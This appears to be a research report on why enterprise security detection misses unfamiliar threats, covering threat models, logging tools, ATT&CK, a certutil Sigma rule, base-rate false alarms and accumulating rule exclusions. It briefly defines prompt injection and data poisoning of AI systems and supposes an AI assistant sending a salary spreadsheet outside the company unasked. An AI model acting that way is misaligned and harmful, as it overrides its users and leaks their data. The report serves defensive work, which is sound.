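# Why enterprise security misses threats it was not designed to detect, and how threat models can be widened for AI systems

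## What a threat model is and what enterprise security tools record

Enterprise security protects an organisation's computers, accounts and data against theft, damage and misuse. Part of it is prevention, such as fixing flawed software and limiting who can open which files. The rest is detection. Computers, networks and applications record what happens on them, and security staff call these records telemetry. Software searches the telemetry for signs of an attack and raises alerts, which analysts investigate. Someone has to decide in advance which records to keep and which signs to look for. Those decisions depend on assumptions about who might attack and how, and a threat model is an explicit statement of those assumptions.

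### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes the asset an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, the route they might take and the harm they could cause. For a payroll database, the attacker might be a thief outside the company, the route a clerk's stolen password, and the harm a month's wages sent to the wrong bank accounts. If one of these parts changes, the defence has to change too. For example, stronger passwords would not stop the clerk from stealing the wages, because the clerk already has a valid password.

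Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a "threat" as an action that can cause harm, and notes that some security people use the word for the attacker instead. So a "new threat" may be a new method of attack or just a new attacker using an old method, and it's mainly new methods that get past existing defences.

*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model more narrowly, as the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has. Designers use the model to identify the threats that matter and to rule others out of scope, since nearly every system falls to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. For example, the guide's own model of the internet assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the line between two computers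 but has not compromised the computers themselves. A threat can therefore be missing from a model because someone ruled it out or because nobody thought of it, and only in the first case is there a written decision that somebody can revisit.

People build threat models by asking questions. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, lists four: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Most of the trouble with unexpected attacks starts at the second question. Some methods for answering it begin with what is at risk. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), for example, begins with selected data. Other methods begin with the attacker or with known techniques, and the Manifesto warns against focusing too much on any one of these.

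STRIDE, from Microsoft, is one of three common aids to threat modeling. It lists six kinds of threat for designers to check while a system is still easy to change. The letters stand for spoofing (using someone else's login), tampering (altering data), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights that one should not have).

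*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) describes an intrusion as a kill chain, a sequence of seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponisation (packing a remote-control program into a file such as a PDF), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The intruder must complete every phase, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

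ATT&CK is a catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, compiles mainly from public reports of incidents. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as an attacker's goal, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique as a way of reaching it. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for enterprise networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

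### What the tools record

The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, lists fourteen categories of log in rough order of priority in *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*. The list is a good guide to what a careful organisation records. In a typical company, five kinds of tool produce, check or gather most of these records, and the first four were designed with particular attackers in mind.

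A firewall stands between networks and passes or blocks traffic according to rules about addresses and types of connection. It mostly records which machine tried to reach which other machine, when, and whether the connection went through. The Directorate recommends keeping logs of blocked inbound traffic and allowed outbound traffic, but treats logs of allowed inbound traffic as optional. The expected attacker is an outsider trying to get in, or a hijacked machine inside the network contacting its controller. Rescorla and Korver note that many firewalls drop packets that arrive from outside under a forged inside address, which gives no protection against an attacker who is already inside.

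Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software on individual computers that watches programs, files and logins. The Directorate puts it first. It keeps detailed records of programs started, files downloaded, recent commands, network connections, scheduled tasks and changes to system settings. The attacker in this threat model gets a hostile program running on a machine and wants to keep it there, which matches the exploitation and installation stages of the kill chain almost exactly.

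Identity management systems hold the organisation's accounts and control what each can do. They record successful and failed logins, password resets, new accounts and changes to permissions. Their designers expected an attacker who has no valid account and must guess, steal or create one, or who has a minor account and wants one with more permissions. An attacker who uses a working account within its permissions is much harder to detect. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) advises organisations to collect data on account use, but adds that use of a valid account would rarely justify an alert without further context.

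Data loss prevention (DLP) software reads the content of outgoing email, uploads and copies to removable drives, and compares it with patterns such as credit card numbers or a "confidential" label. It typically records the match, the account and the destination. It is suited to catching a careless or disloyal employee, or an intruder in the last phase of the kill chain, who moves recognisable data out through a channel it covers. Ordinary mail logs hold much less. For mail systems, the Directorate asks for the sender, recipients, subject, attachment names and the reputation of the sending address, but not the text.

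The fifth tool is the central log system, or SIEM (security information and event management). It gathers telemetry from the other tools and runs detection rules over it. A detection rule is a stored pattern, such as twenty failed logins followed by a successful one, that triggers an alert when records match it. Many SIEMs also offer anomaly detection, which learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alert on departures from it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) covers both methods. A SIEM's assumptions about attackers largely come from the tools that feed it and the people who write its rules.

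### An AI assistant at work

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text, for example by answering a question. On its own it can only produce text. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other software. Each request it makes to another program, such as to read a file or send an email, is a tool call. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025), a paper from Intel, stresses that agents act through existing applications on behalf of users. This matters for detection because those applications keep writing the same logs as they did before agents used them.

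A company might give its staff an AI assistant that can read staff email and internal documents and send messages. If an employee asks it to answer a customer's question about a late delivery, the model first outputs a tool call to search the mailbox. Software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's input text. The model then requests the delivery schedule, which is added in the same way, and finally outputs a call to send the reply. Every call runs with the employee's permissions.

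If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the company's firewall records an encrypted connection to the supplier. EDR on the employee's laptop records a browser or a chat program behaving as usual. The identity system records a login, the document store records an opened file, and the mail log records a sender, a recipient and a subject. These records are accurate, but they don't include the employee's request or the text that the model read between calls, so an analyst could not tell from them whether the employee wanted that reply sent.

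The missing text may well exist, since a supplier can store it and pass it on, but the company has to arrange for that. None of the Australian Signals Directorate's fourteen categories is for AI assistants, although a broad entry such as the whole audit log of Microsoft Office 365 might include some of their activity. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, says that traditional monitoring concentrates on network traffic and system calls (requests from programs to the operating system), while monitoring AI systems also requires records of prompts, the text that users and programs send to a model. It adds that identity systems assume human users with predictable habits, whereas AI systems may read data continuously and interact with several systems at once.

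### The argument and the people who make it

This report examines the argument that designers fit security tools to the threats in their threat models, and take most of those threats from attacks already observed, so an attack that resembles none of them can pass without an alert. According to this argument, AI systems are open to several such attacks. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model will read, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and a rival can use it without permission to copy a model. In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose.

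The argument shows only that such attacks may get through, not how often they do or how much damage they cause compared with familiar attacks.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026) write in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models remain essential but do not fully capture the routes of attack that AI opens. Stronger claims tend to come from people with something to sell. In SecurityInfoWatch's *7 Blind Spots AI Agents Create for Security Teams*, Brad LaPorte, chief marketing officer of the security vendor Morphisec, argues that EDR, SIEM, DLP and identity tools all fall short. He recommends stopping hostile code at the moment it runs, which is what Morphisec's products do. Evan Powell, in SC Media's *AI is changing the game for cyber defenders*, argues that the usual systems look for known malicious patterns and recommends deep learning. He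 founded DeepTempo, which sells deep-learning detection. CoSAI writes that enterprises "urgently need AI security products".

Although this doesn't make them wrong, it is a reason to ask for evidence. LaPorte lists seven blind spots but gives no count of attacks that a tool missed.

The strong versions also conflate detecting known malicious patterns with detecting anomalies. Powell lists both among the capabilities of traditional systems. But anomaly detection needs no earlier example of an attack, so the claim that "the tools only look for known threats" is not true of it. If it fails against unfamiliar attacks, it must fail for some other reason.

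The other confusion is between attackers who use AI and attacks on AI systems. LaPorte opens with PromptLock, ransomware that uses a language model to write its own code, and then turns to the behaviour of a company's own agents. An attacker with AI help may still do the old things, only faster. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, mapped 832 accounts it had banned for malicious activity onto ATT&CK and found AI use across all 14 tactics then in the catalogue. It chose accounts it knew enough about to map, so the sample can't show how much activity would have fitted badly. Still, plenty of AI-assisted crime evidently fits the existing catalogue. Attacks on the assistant itself are harder to cover with existing threat models.

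The argument also predates AI agents. In 2011, Hutchins and colleagues argued that organisations relied on anti-virus software and patching, which suited automated viruses and worms, but patient human intruders got past both. They proposed studying observed attacks more closely, because intruders have to reuse tools and infrastructure when building everything afresh each time costs too much. In their example, an intruder fails in December and returns in March with new packaging and a new delivery route, which evade the updated defences. But the exploit is the same, and at least one defence works on each attempt. Such reuse is probably the best reason for fitting detection to known attacks, which works as long as the next attack repeats some part of an earlier one.

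### Three ways of going unseen

Saying that security tools "missed" an incident can mean three different things, and each needs a different fix. Suppose a company's AI assistant sends a spreadsheet of salaries to an outside address without any employee asking it to.

The attack may be unrecorded, with no trace in the telemetry. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, the machines that manage Windows accounts, so its SIEM lacks the events from the other two. An incident can also be partly recorded. At the company, the mail log contains the message, but the text that led the model to send the spreadsheet is unrecorded if nobody collects it. Organisations leave some of these gaps by choice, because storage and analysis cost money. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works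 beyond government*, the American cyber security agency CISA warns that loading everything into one analytics platform becomes expensive and brittle as volume rises.

An attack may also be unmatched, meaning that a record of it exists but no rule matches that record. For example, the mail log may show an employee's account sending an attachment to an outsider. This happens all day, so no sensible analyst would write a rule against it. A rule can also exist but raise no alert because of an exclusion, a condition added to suppress its alerts in a stated circumstance. If a rule raises an alert whenever an account opens hundreds of documents in an hour, the security team may well exempt the assistant because it does that every morning.

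Finally, an analyst may dismiss the attack. Suppose the DLP software does recognise the spreadsheet and raises an alert. The analyst sees a genuine account, an approved program and a user with the right to open the file, and closes the case as a false alarm. This is reasonable when hundreds of similar alerts are in the queue, though how reasonable depends on the base rate, the share of all recorded events that belong to real attacks. The Directorate calls this alert fatigue. It also reports that security teams more often collect too much data than too little, which makes good rules harder to write. If a company responds to an unrecorded attack by logging everything, its analysts may dismiss the next attack.

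## How observed attacks become detection rules

Many detection rules begin with a published account of an attack. Researchers describe what the attacker did, MITRE catalogues the actions, and rule writers identify which record would show one of those actions and write a pattern to match it. Each stage loses some of the detail.

### From an incident report to a catalogue entry

In November 2018, somebody posing as a US-based nuclear security expert sent emails about North Korea to at least one American university and one research institute. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the emails in February 2019 and found links to suspected North Korean campaigns. An attached Excel file contained a macro, a small embedded program, which fetched malicious scripts that Unit 42 named BabyShark. The scripts ran thirteen ordinary Windows commands, including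 `whoami` and `ipconfig /all`, to collect information about the computer, and saved the output in a log file. They used certutil, a Windows program for managing security certificates, to encode the file as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, then uploaded the encoded copy and deleted both files. Certutil comes with Windows, so the attackers didn't have to install an encoding program.

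MITRE's *BabyShark (S0414)* breaks this behaviour into sixteen techniques and sub-techniques, nine of which cite the February report. It classifies the `ipconfig` command as System Network Configuration Discovery and the `certutil` step as Standard Encoding. It leaves out the think tank, the expert and the subject of the emails so that a bank or a hospital can use the rest.

Sources classify this use of the program differently. MITRE's *certutil* (2017) puts it under another technique, Archive via Utility, and the best-known fields of a public detection rule for it list a third, Obfuscated Files or Information. Someone who measures coverage by counting techniques could count the same command under any of the three.

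MITRE's researchers built ATT&CK to test detection. Starting in 2010, they imitated known attackers' methods on a live part of MITRE's network. According to Strom and colleagues, their main measure of success was "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" The first version of ATT&CK, in 2013, mainly covered Windows, and the first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques.

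The entries still draw largely on public reports, mostly about advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups, often working for governments, that stay in a network for a long time. Strom and colleagues argue that tying entries to incidents keeps out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are difficult or achieve little. They also say the catalogue is about external attackers, so dishonest employees are not its main subject.

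Strom and colleagues distinguish four grades of evidence that attackers use a technique: public reports, private reports, signs of use that people can't discuss openly, and no sign of use at all. A technique in the last grade can still enter the catalogue if security researchers have published it and MITRE expects attackers to take it up, as they have with earlier research. Strom and colleagues also acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public.

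When someone proposes a new behaviour, MITRE also considers how a defender would detect it. Process injection, which means hiding code inside a running program, has its own entry because many groups use it and it differs enough from related methods. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input, is very common but has no entry of its own. MITRE treats it as one way of exploiting a public-facing server, partly because defenders detect and prevent its variants in much the same way.

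### The Impact tactic

Until April 2019, ATT&CK had no tactic for attacks meant to cause damage. Its tactics suited a spy, who gets into a network, explores it, steals passwords, collects files and sends them out. Ransomware instead encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money for the key, and wipers destroy the contents of disks. The 2018 edition of the design paper by Strom and colleagues counts 219 techniques for enterprise networks but has no tactic for destruction.

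MITRE added a tactic called Impact on 30 April 2019, with 14 techniques. The security company Tripwire (2019) lists Data Encrypted for Impact, Disk Structure Wipe and Network Denial of Service among them. Strom and colleagues (2020) explain that the existing tactics did not cover disruptive and destructive attacks, and point to the rise of targeted ransomware, wipers, manipulated financial transactions and large denial-of-service attacks.

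STRIDE's six threat categories already included tampering and denial of service, and both fit within the traditional division of security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Anyone working through either list would have considered destructive attacks without waiting for an incident. MITRE added them later because it had started with espionage and included other goals only as attackers displayed them.

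Companies could still have had some defence against ransomware before 2019, because ransomware gangs also have to get in and take over accounts, and ATT&CK covered those steps. Rule writers also don't have to wait for MITRE. The rule *File Encoded To Base64 Via Certutil.EXE* (Roth, Ribeiro and Bencherchali, 2019) is dated 24 February 2019, two days after Unit 42's report, while MITRE's entry cites a copy of the report retrieved in October.

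The catalogue is still growing alongside incidents. In October 2026 MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques, as well as an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. (It keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI.)

### The certutil rule, line by line

Roth and colleagues wrote their rule in Sigma, a text format that software translates into the query language of whichever SIEM a company uses. These are the parts that matter:

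- `references` links to Microsoft's manual for certutil, Unit 42's report on BabyShark, and LOLBAS, a public list of legitimate Windows programs that attackers misuse.
- `tags` gives the ATT&CK tactic and technique, here `attack.stealth` and `attack.t1027`. The first label is recent: MITRE created the Stealth tactic in April 2026 by splitting an older one, Defense Evasion, in two.
- `logsource` selects the records to search. The category is `process_creation` and the product is `windows`, so the rule applies only to records of programs starting on Windows computers.
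- `selection_img` contains two tests, and a record has to pass only one of them. Either the program's path ends in `\certutil.exe`, or the original name stored inside the program file is `CertUtil.exe`. The second test still works if an attacker renames the program.
- `selection_cli` requires `-encode` in the command line, which is the full text of the command that started the program. A modifier, `windash`, also accepts a slash or another kind of dash in place of the hyphen.
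- `condition` requires a record to pass both selections.
- `falsepositives` warns that legitimate encoding will trigger some alerts and advises users to add filters, which means exclusions.
- `level` rates the alert as medium.

BabyShark's command was `certutil -f -encode` followed by two file names, so it matches the rule. An analyst would get a medium-severity alert and could look up the computer, the account and the command. A narrower version of the rule, detection.fyi's *File In Suspicious Location Encoded To Base64 Via Certutil.EXE*, raises a high-severity alert if the command also includes one of several suspicious folders. One of these is `\AppData\Roaming\`, where BabyShark's log file would normally be, so the attack would probably have triggered both rules.

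The `logsource` lines matter most for what the rule can miss. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) annotate this same rule in *The Exclusion Ratchet* and write that its log source "bounds what the rule can ever see". According to MITRE's *Process Creation* (2021), the records in this log source mark the start of a program and can include its arguments and the program that launched it. Windows can write these records itself, as event 4688, or a company can install Sysmon, a free Microsoft logging tool that MITRE recommends for recording command lines.

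If a company collects neither, or collects them without the command line, the rule can never match, even though it is enabled in the SIEM. If the malware does its own Base64 encoding, certutil never starts, so there is no record to match. The same happens when an AI assistant writes a salary spreadsheet into an email as Base64, because no new program has to start on the employee's computer. Rewriting the lines under `selection_img` and `selection_cli` wouldn't help in any of these cases.

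Even so, process records are a sensible place to start. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, counts 452 ATT&CK techniques for which they are relevant. In MITRE's design paper for the catalogue, each technique lists the data sources that could reveal it, so that a company can work out what it could detect with process monitoring alone. In October 2025 MITRE replaced these lists and the accompanying notes with more specific detection strategies.

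The rule also checks each record separately. BabyShark's upload came immediately after the encoding, but it produces its own record, of PowerShell starting, and the rule can't connect the two. MITRE's *Data Encoding* (2020) recommends looking for this sequence, in which an encoding program runs and the computer soon afterwards sends out far more data than it receives. The sequence should distinguish theft from an administrator's harmless use much better than the command alone, but detecting it requires both network and process records, and a system that can join them. Since August 2024, Sigma has supported rules that correlate several records, according to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, but the certutil rule isn't one of them.

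### How many techniques have rules

Strom and colleagues warn against trying to cover everything in ATT&CK, which they call unrealistic, and say that the catalogue is not a checklist. Their example is `ipconfig`, one of the commands that BabyShark ran. Attackers use it to learn about a network, and technicians use it to troubleshoot broken connections. Alerting on every use would be excessive, and it may be enough to keep a record in case an analyst needs it later.

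Some vendors have advertised full coverage anyway. Between 2018 and 2022, MITRE ran four rounds of public tests on EDR products. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results. In each round, vendors installed their products in a controlled environment, and MITRE imitated one or two known attack groups, step by step. For each step, MITRE noted whether the product recorded nothing, only recorded the event, or identified it as malicious, and how much the product explained about it.

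In the third round, which had 29 participants and imitated the groups Carbanak and FIN7, the vendor CrowdStrike claimed 100% coverage of the attack's 20 steps. Of the 174 smaller steps that made up those 20, its product recorded 152 and raised alarms for 64, or 37% of the total. Shen and colleagues say that other vendors' results were similar. The two percentages probably differ because a product can get credit for a whole step by detecting one small part of it.

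A figure of 37% is less bad than it sounds, since a single good alarm can be enough to start an investigation, and some of the small steps may have been as ordinary as `ipconfig`. But the count is flawed because it gives every step the same weight. In the 2022 round, the Windows program rundll32 loaded a malicious file, and the rest of that attack ran through it. A product that missed this event would have had great difficulty linking the later steps to the earlier ones. Missing another file, which Microsoft Word loaded, would not have affected that link. These results are several years old and are weak evidence of how good today's products are, but any test that counts steps this way has the same flaw.

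More recently, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied SigmaHQ, the public rule collection that contains the certutil rule, as it stood in spring 2026. It covered 329 techniques, with a median of three rules each, but 84 had only one rule. The 329 must include sub-techniques, because ATT&CK has only 227 techniques without them. With sub-techniques, ATT&CK now has 706, so the collection probably covers a little under half. Companies also write private rules and buy products with built-in detection, so this doesn't measure how well any particular company is covered.

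Even these counts rely on labels that nobody checks. Of the 3,110 rules in SigmaHQ's main set, 348 have no technique label. One rule that detects failed attempts to open the database of Windows services is labelled Application Window Discovery, which is a different behaviour. The certutil rule counts towards Obfuscated Files or Information but not Standard Encoding, where MITRE filed BabyShark's use of the same command.

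In *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026) examined how much detection advice ATT&CK offers. They studied 44 groups, malware families and campaigns that had targeted healthcare, which used 333 techniques between them. A 2024 version of ATT&CK had detection advice for 294 of these. The average number of data sources per technique ranged from 0.67 for reconnaissance to 5.0 for exfiltration, the removal of stolen data. Impact, a category added in 2019, averaged 4.45.

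Rahi and colleagues conclude that the advice is thinnest where attackers now concentrate their effort, but their numbers support only a weaker claim. Much reconnaissance happens on public websites or on the attacker's own machines, where a company has no sensors, so it is unsurprising that the study counts few data sources there. A technique with few data sources can also still be easy to detect. Rahi and colleagues write that attackers who rely on three thinly covered techniques, one of them the Windows command shell, operate in a "near-complete detection vacuum". But they count two data sources for the command shell, and the certutil rule works with one.

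### Why attackers get past a covered technique

When a company marks a technique as covered, it usually means that the company has a rule for at least one way of carrying it out. MITRE calls each specific way a procedure, and Strom and colleagues point out that defenders often can't know every procedure in advance. For example, a company might record every use of `ipconfig`, but an attacker could get the same information from the PowerShell command `Get-NetIPConfiguration`.

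In the 2025 wiper attacks in Poland, attackers used certutil to decode a file, according to MITRE. The rule that cites BabyShark requires the option `-encode`, so it wouldn't have matched. detection.fyi lists a separate rule for decoding with certutil, and a company with both rules would have had a better chance of an alert. Attackers can also look for such gaps. Uetz and colleagues designed evasions for widely used SIEM rules and defeated nearly half of the rules in a live company network, according to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran.

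Sometimes the logs contain individual traces of an attack, but nobody puts them together. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers reached their victims through a software supplier and stayed for about 14 months before the disclosure in December 2020. The victims' logs already held unusual network lookups, suspicious uses of rundll32 and irregular login tokens. Analysts later matched the campaign to more than 70 ATT&CK techniques, but only by combining several security companies' reports by hand. The example doesn't show how much of the recorded activity matched no detection rule and how much analysts dismissed.

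Lupinacci and colleagues blame the dependence on existing rules, which in practice cover only a fraction of ATT&CK. They built a system that condenses the raw records into a graph of the attacker's activity, from which a language model suggests techniques. On 347 small simulated attacks on Linux computers, the best locally run model included the right technique in its first five suggestions 67% of the time. A stronger cloud model did 24 to 28 percentage points better. But the system has to be given the time of the attack, and its design assumes that one occurred. It could speed up explaining an attack and writing the next rule, but it would not have discovered the SolarWinds attack by itself.

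Even a rule that fits the attack perfectly can fail if an exclusion covers the case or if an analyst has too many alerts to look at this one properly.

### Why evidence is a reasonable starting point

Even so, it makes sense to start from observed attacks. There are an enormous number of ways to misuse a Windows computer, most of which attackers will never try. Every rule takes time to write and maintain, and most produce some false alarms. A company therefore has to choose which methods to cover, and past attacks are probably its best guide.

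Different attackers often use the same tools. MITRE names fourteen groups that have used certutil, including several espionage groups and the Medusa ransomware gang. *Top 15 Techniques*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, finds that most of the techniques it lists abuse legitimate system tools. Rules about certutil are therefore useful to many companies that North Korea does not target.

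An observed attack also gives rule writers data to test against. The certutil rule comes with a link to test data, so its maintainers can check that an edit hasn't broken it. If nobody has carried out an attack yet, the rule writer has to simulate it and guess at the details. Security researchers do this, but a wrong guess can produce a rule that never matches the real attack.

Waiting for reports of attacks before writing rules works less well for new technology. Attackers have targeted Windows for decades, so defenders have many incidents to learn from, whereas a company that installed an AI assistant last month has few. If the company waits for reports, it will have hardly any rules for the assistant, even if the assistant is easy to attack.

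A rule can match more activity beyond the observed attack when its writer leaves out more of that attack's details. Unit 42 published the digital fingerprints of BabyShark's malicious files, and a rule based on those would match the same files and almost nothing else. Roth and colleagues left out the files, the folder and the attackers' server, so their rule matches any use of one program with one option. It can detect attackers who have nothing to do with BabyShark, but it also raises an alert when an administrator encodes a file for a legitimate reason.

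## How false alarms limit both rules and anomaly detection

A single false alarm from the certutil rule takes an analyst a few minutes to check and does little harm. But companies collect so many records, and so few of them belong to attacks, that even a very accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms. Anomaly detection has the same problem, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on how a detector works.

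### Axelsson's calculation

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small site with a few dozen Unix computers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The computers write a million audit records a day. Attackers attempt two intrusions a day, and each affects ten records. So 20 records in a million belong to intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

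Two numbers describe a detector at this site. The detection rate, P(A|I), is the share of intrusion records that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate, P(A|¬I), is the share of harmless records that raise one. The security officer needs a third number, P(I|A), which is the chance that a record belongs to an intrusion, given that it has raised an alarm. Bayes' theorem supplies it:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

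The top of the fraction is the share of all records that belong to intrusions and raise alarms. The bottom is the share of all records that raise alarms for any reason.

Suppose the detector never misses an intrusion record and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000. Then

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{0.00002 \times 1}{0.00002 \times 1 + 0.99998 \times 0.00001} \approx \frac{2}{3}$$

In a day, all 20 intrusion records raise alarms, and so do about 10 of the 999,980 harmless ones. So about 66% of the alarms are real. (The paper misprints this as 0.66%, but correctly describes it as about two thirds.)

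Even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 produces about 1,000 false alarms a day if there are about a million harmless records. The 20 real alarms then make up only about 2% of the total.

Missing some attacks changes this figure much less. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusion records and keeps the lower false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are real. The false alarm rate has a far larger effect because harmless records outnumber intrusion records by about 50,000 to one.

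Axelsson thought that if only a small share of alarms were real, the officer would soon learn to ignore them all, even at a site with few enough alarms to check every one. He compared this with burglar alarms, which are easier to get past in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms. He also warned that making a pattern more general to catch more variants of an attack increases the risk of false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, likewise found that, in practice, rules that match a general characteristic of malicious behaviour add significantly to analysts' workload.

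Axelsson acknowledges that his inputs were guesses, and his calculation treats every record separately. In practice, an analyst can often investigate ten related alarms as one case, and software can combine several weak signs before raising an alert. Both help, but they would have to help a great deal to make up for a ratio of 50,000 to one. Axelsson also expected the ratio to get worse, since faster computers write more records and attacks probably don't increase at the same rate.

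### Alert volumes in a working security operations centre

Companies rarely let outsiders study their alerts, but *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analyses 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre has about 17,000 users and nine people in its security operations centre, the team that watches for and responds to attacks.

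The network produced an average of 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020. By December 2020 the team had tuned its rules, and the average from then on was 24,000 a day. Software handled 45% of these later alerts automatically, mainly by blocking the addresses they came from, which left nearly 14,000 a day.

Only 1,114 of the 14.4 million later alerts, or about 0.01%, came from successful attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts, nearly all of them scans of the network for weak points. At least 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Yang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of the remaining 24%.

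The centre's 0.01% is not directly comparable with Axelsson's 2%, because he counted attempted intrusions. By his definition, the centre's figure would be at least 27%. Which figure matters depends on whether analysts can act on an alert about a failed scan, and for most scans they probably can't.

It is hard to write a rule that avoids the benign triggers. Security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences caused 2.7 million of them, and failures in the logging system caused 2.5 million. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking. A hired tester's scan can look the same in the records as a criminal's, so an analyst can tell them apart only by knowing which testers the centre had hired.

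For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and then studied the views of 21 in more depth. The practitioners confirmed that their tools had high false-positive rates, but most of these "false positives" turned out to be benign triggers.

Real attacks can account for very few of a day's alerts. When someone used an internal account at the Illinois centre to mine Bitcoin, the team caught it, even though only one of that day's 24,921 alerts was relevant.

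The Illinois network is unusually open so that outside researchers can use its computers, and it probably attracts more scans than a company's network would. Alert counts elsewhere vary widely. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. It notes that no standard benchmark exists. Some of the variation probably comes from counting alerts at different stages. At the operations centre described in *SherAgent* (2026), filtering reduces thousands of raw alerts a day to hundreds.

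Even the low figures mean a lot of work. Analysts in the *SherAgent* study needed 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 100 alerts would take 25 hours, about a full day's work for three people. Many alerts take less time, but a team that gets hundreds a day has to close some quickly or not look at them at all. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, still lists Axelsson's base-rate problem among the primary causes of alert fatigue.

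### Exclusions accumulate

A team with a noisy rule has few good options. It can rarely stop the harmless activity, because that might mean making another department change its backup software. It could rewrite the rule, but the record may contain nothing that distinguishes the harmless case from the malicious one. Lowering the rule's severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule removes its coverage. So the team usually adds an exclusion, which is quick and leaves the rest of the rule working. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran call this the rational choice.

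One example is a Sigma rule that raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of Defender, the built-in antivirus program. Upgrading Defender removes its tasks and adds them again, so every upgrade raised an alert. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion to prevent this and wrote the reason beside it. The exclusion was sensible, but neither the rule nor the collection's records give a date or condition for reconsidering it.

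Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied what happens to such exclusions over time. They wrote a program to compare successive versions of each rule across nine years of the SigmaHQ collection, during which maintainers revised the logic of rules 8,234 times. The program counted an exclusion as added if the rule's exclusions grew and the rest of the rule gained no conditions that widened its coverage.

Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. The growth was spread across many rules. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended with more exclusions and only 37 ended with fewer. Maintainers also kept adding exclusions after the first weeks of adjustment, and the median rule was 492 days old when one was added.

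Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years, using a survival analysis method that accounts for exclusions too recent to have been followed for that long. When maintainers did remove an exclusion, they did so within a year 76% of the time.

Exclusions persisted at similar rates whether or not another rule in the collection covered the same ATT&CK technique. Of the 71 exclusions on rules that were the only one for their technique, 63 (89%) were still in place, compared with 1,093 of the 1,268 (86%) on rules whose technique had other cover. The difference is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.49), though with only 71 exclusions in the smaller group, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Exclusions on a technique's only rule are the riskiest because no other rule in the collection can raise the alert, but the study found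 no evidence that maintainers review them first.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, but haven't tested, that exclusions persist because people usually review a rule when it has raised an alert. An exclusion stops the alert, so nobody has a reason to look at that part of the rule again. One rule they trace, for a Windows component that both backup programs and ransomware load, acquired 27 exclusions. Twenty-four are still there, and maintainers only respelled the other three. One broad exclusion has stood unchanged for three and a half years, although its comment asks each company to replace it with the exact applications that company uses.

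The counts are approximate. One of the authors checked the program by labelling 120 revisions by hand. He couldn't decide 27 from the text alone, and he agreed with about 83% of the added exclusions he could judge, so the true number of added exclusions is probably nearer 1,360 than 1,642. The program also misses some narrowing, for example when a maintainer replaces several specific exclusions with one broad one. The ratio of additions to withdrawals should be more reliable than either count, because mistakes affect both.

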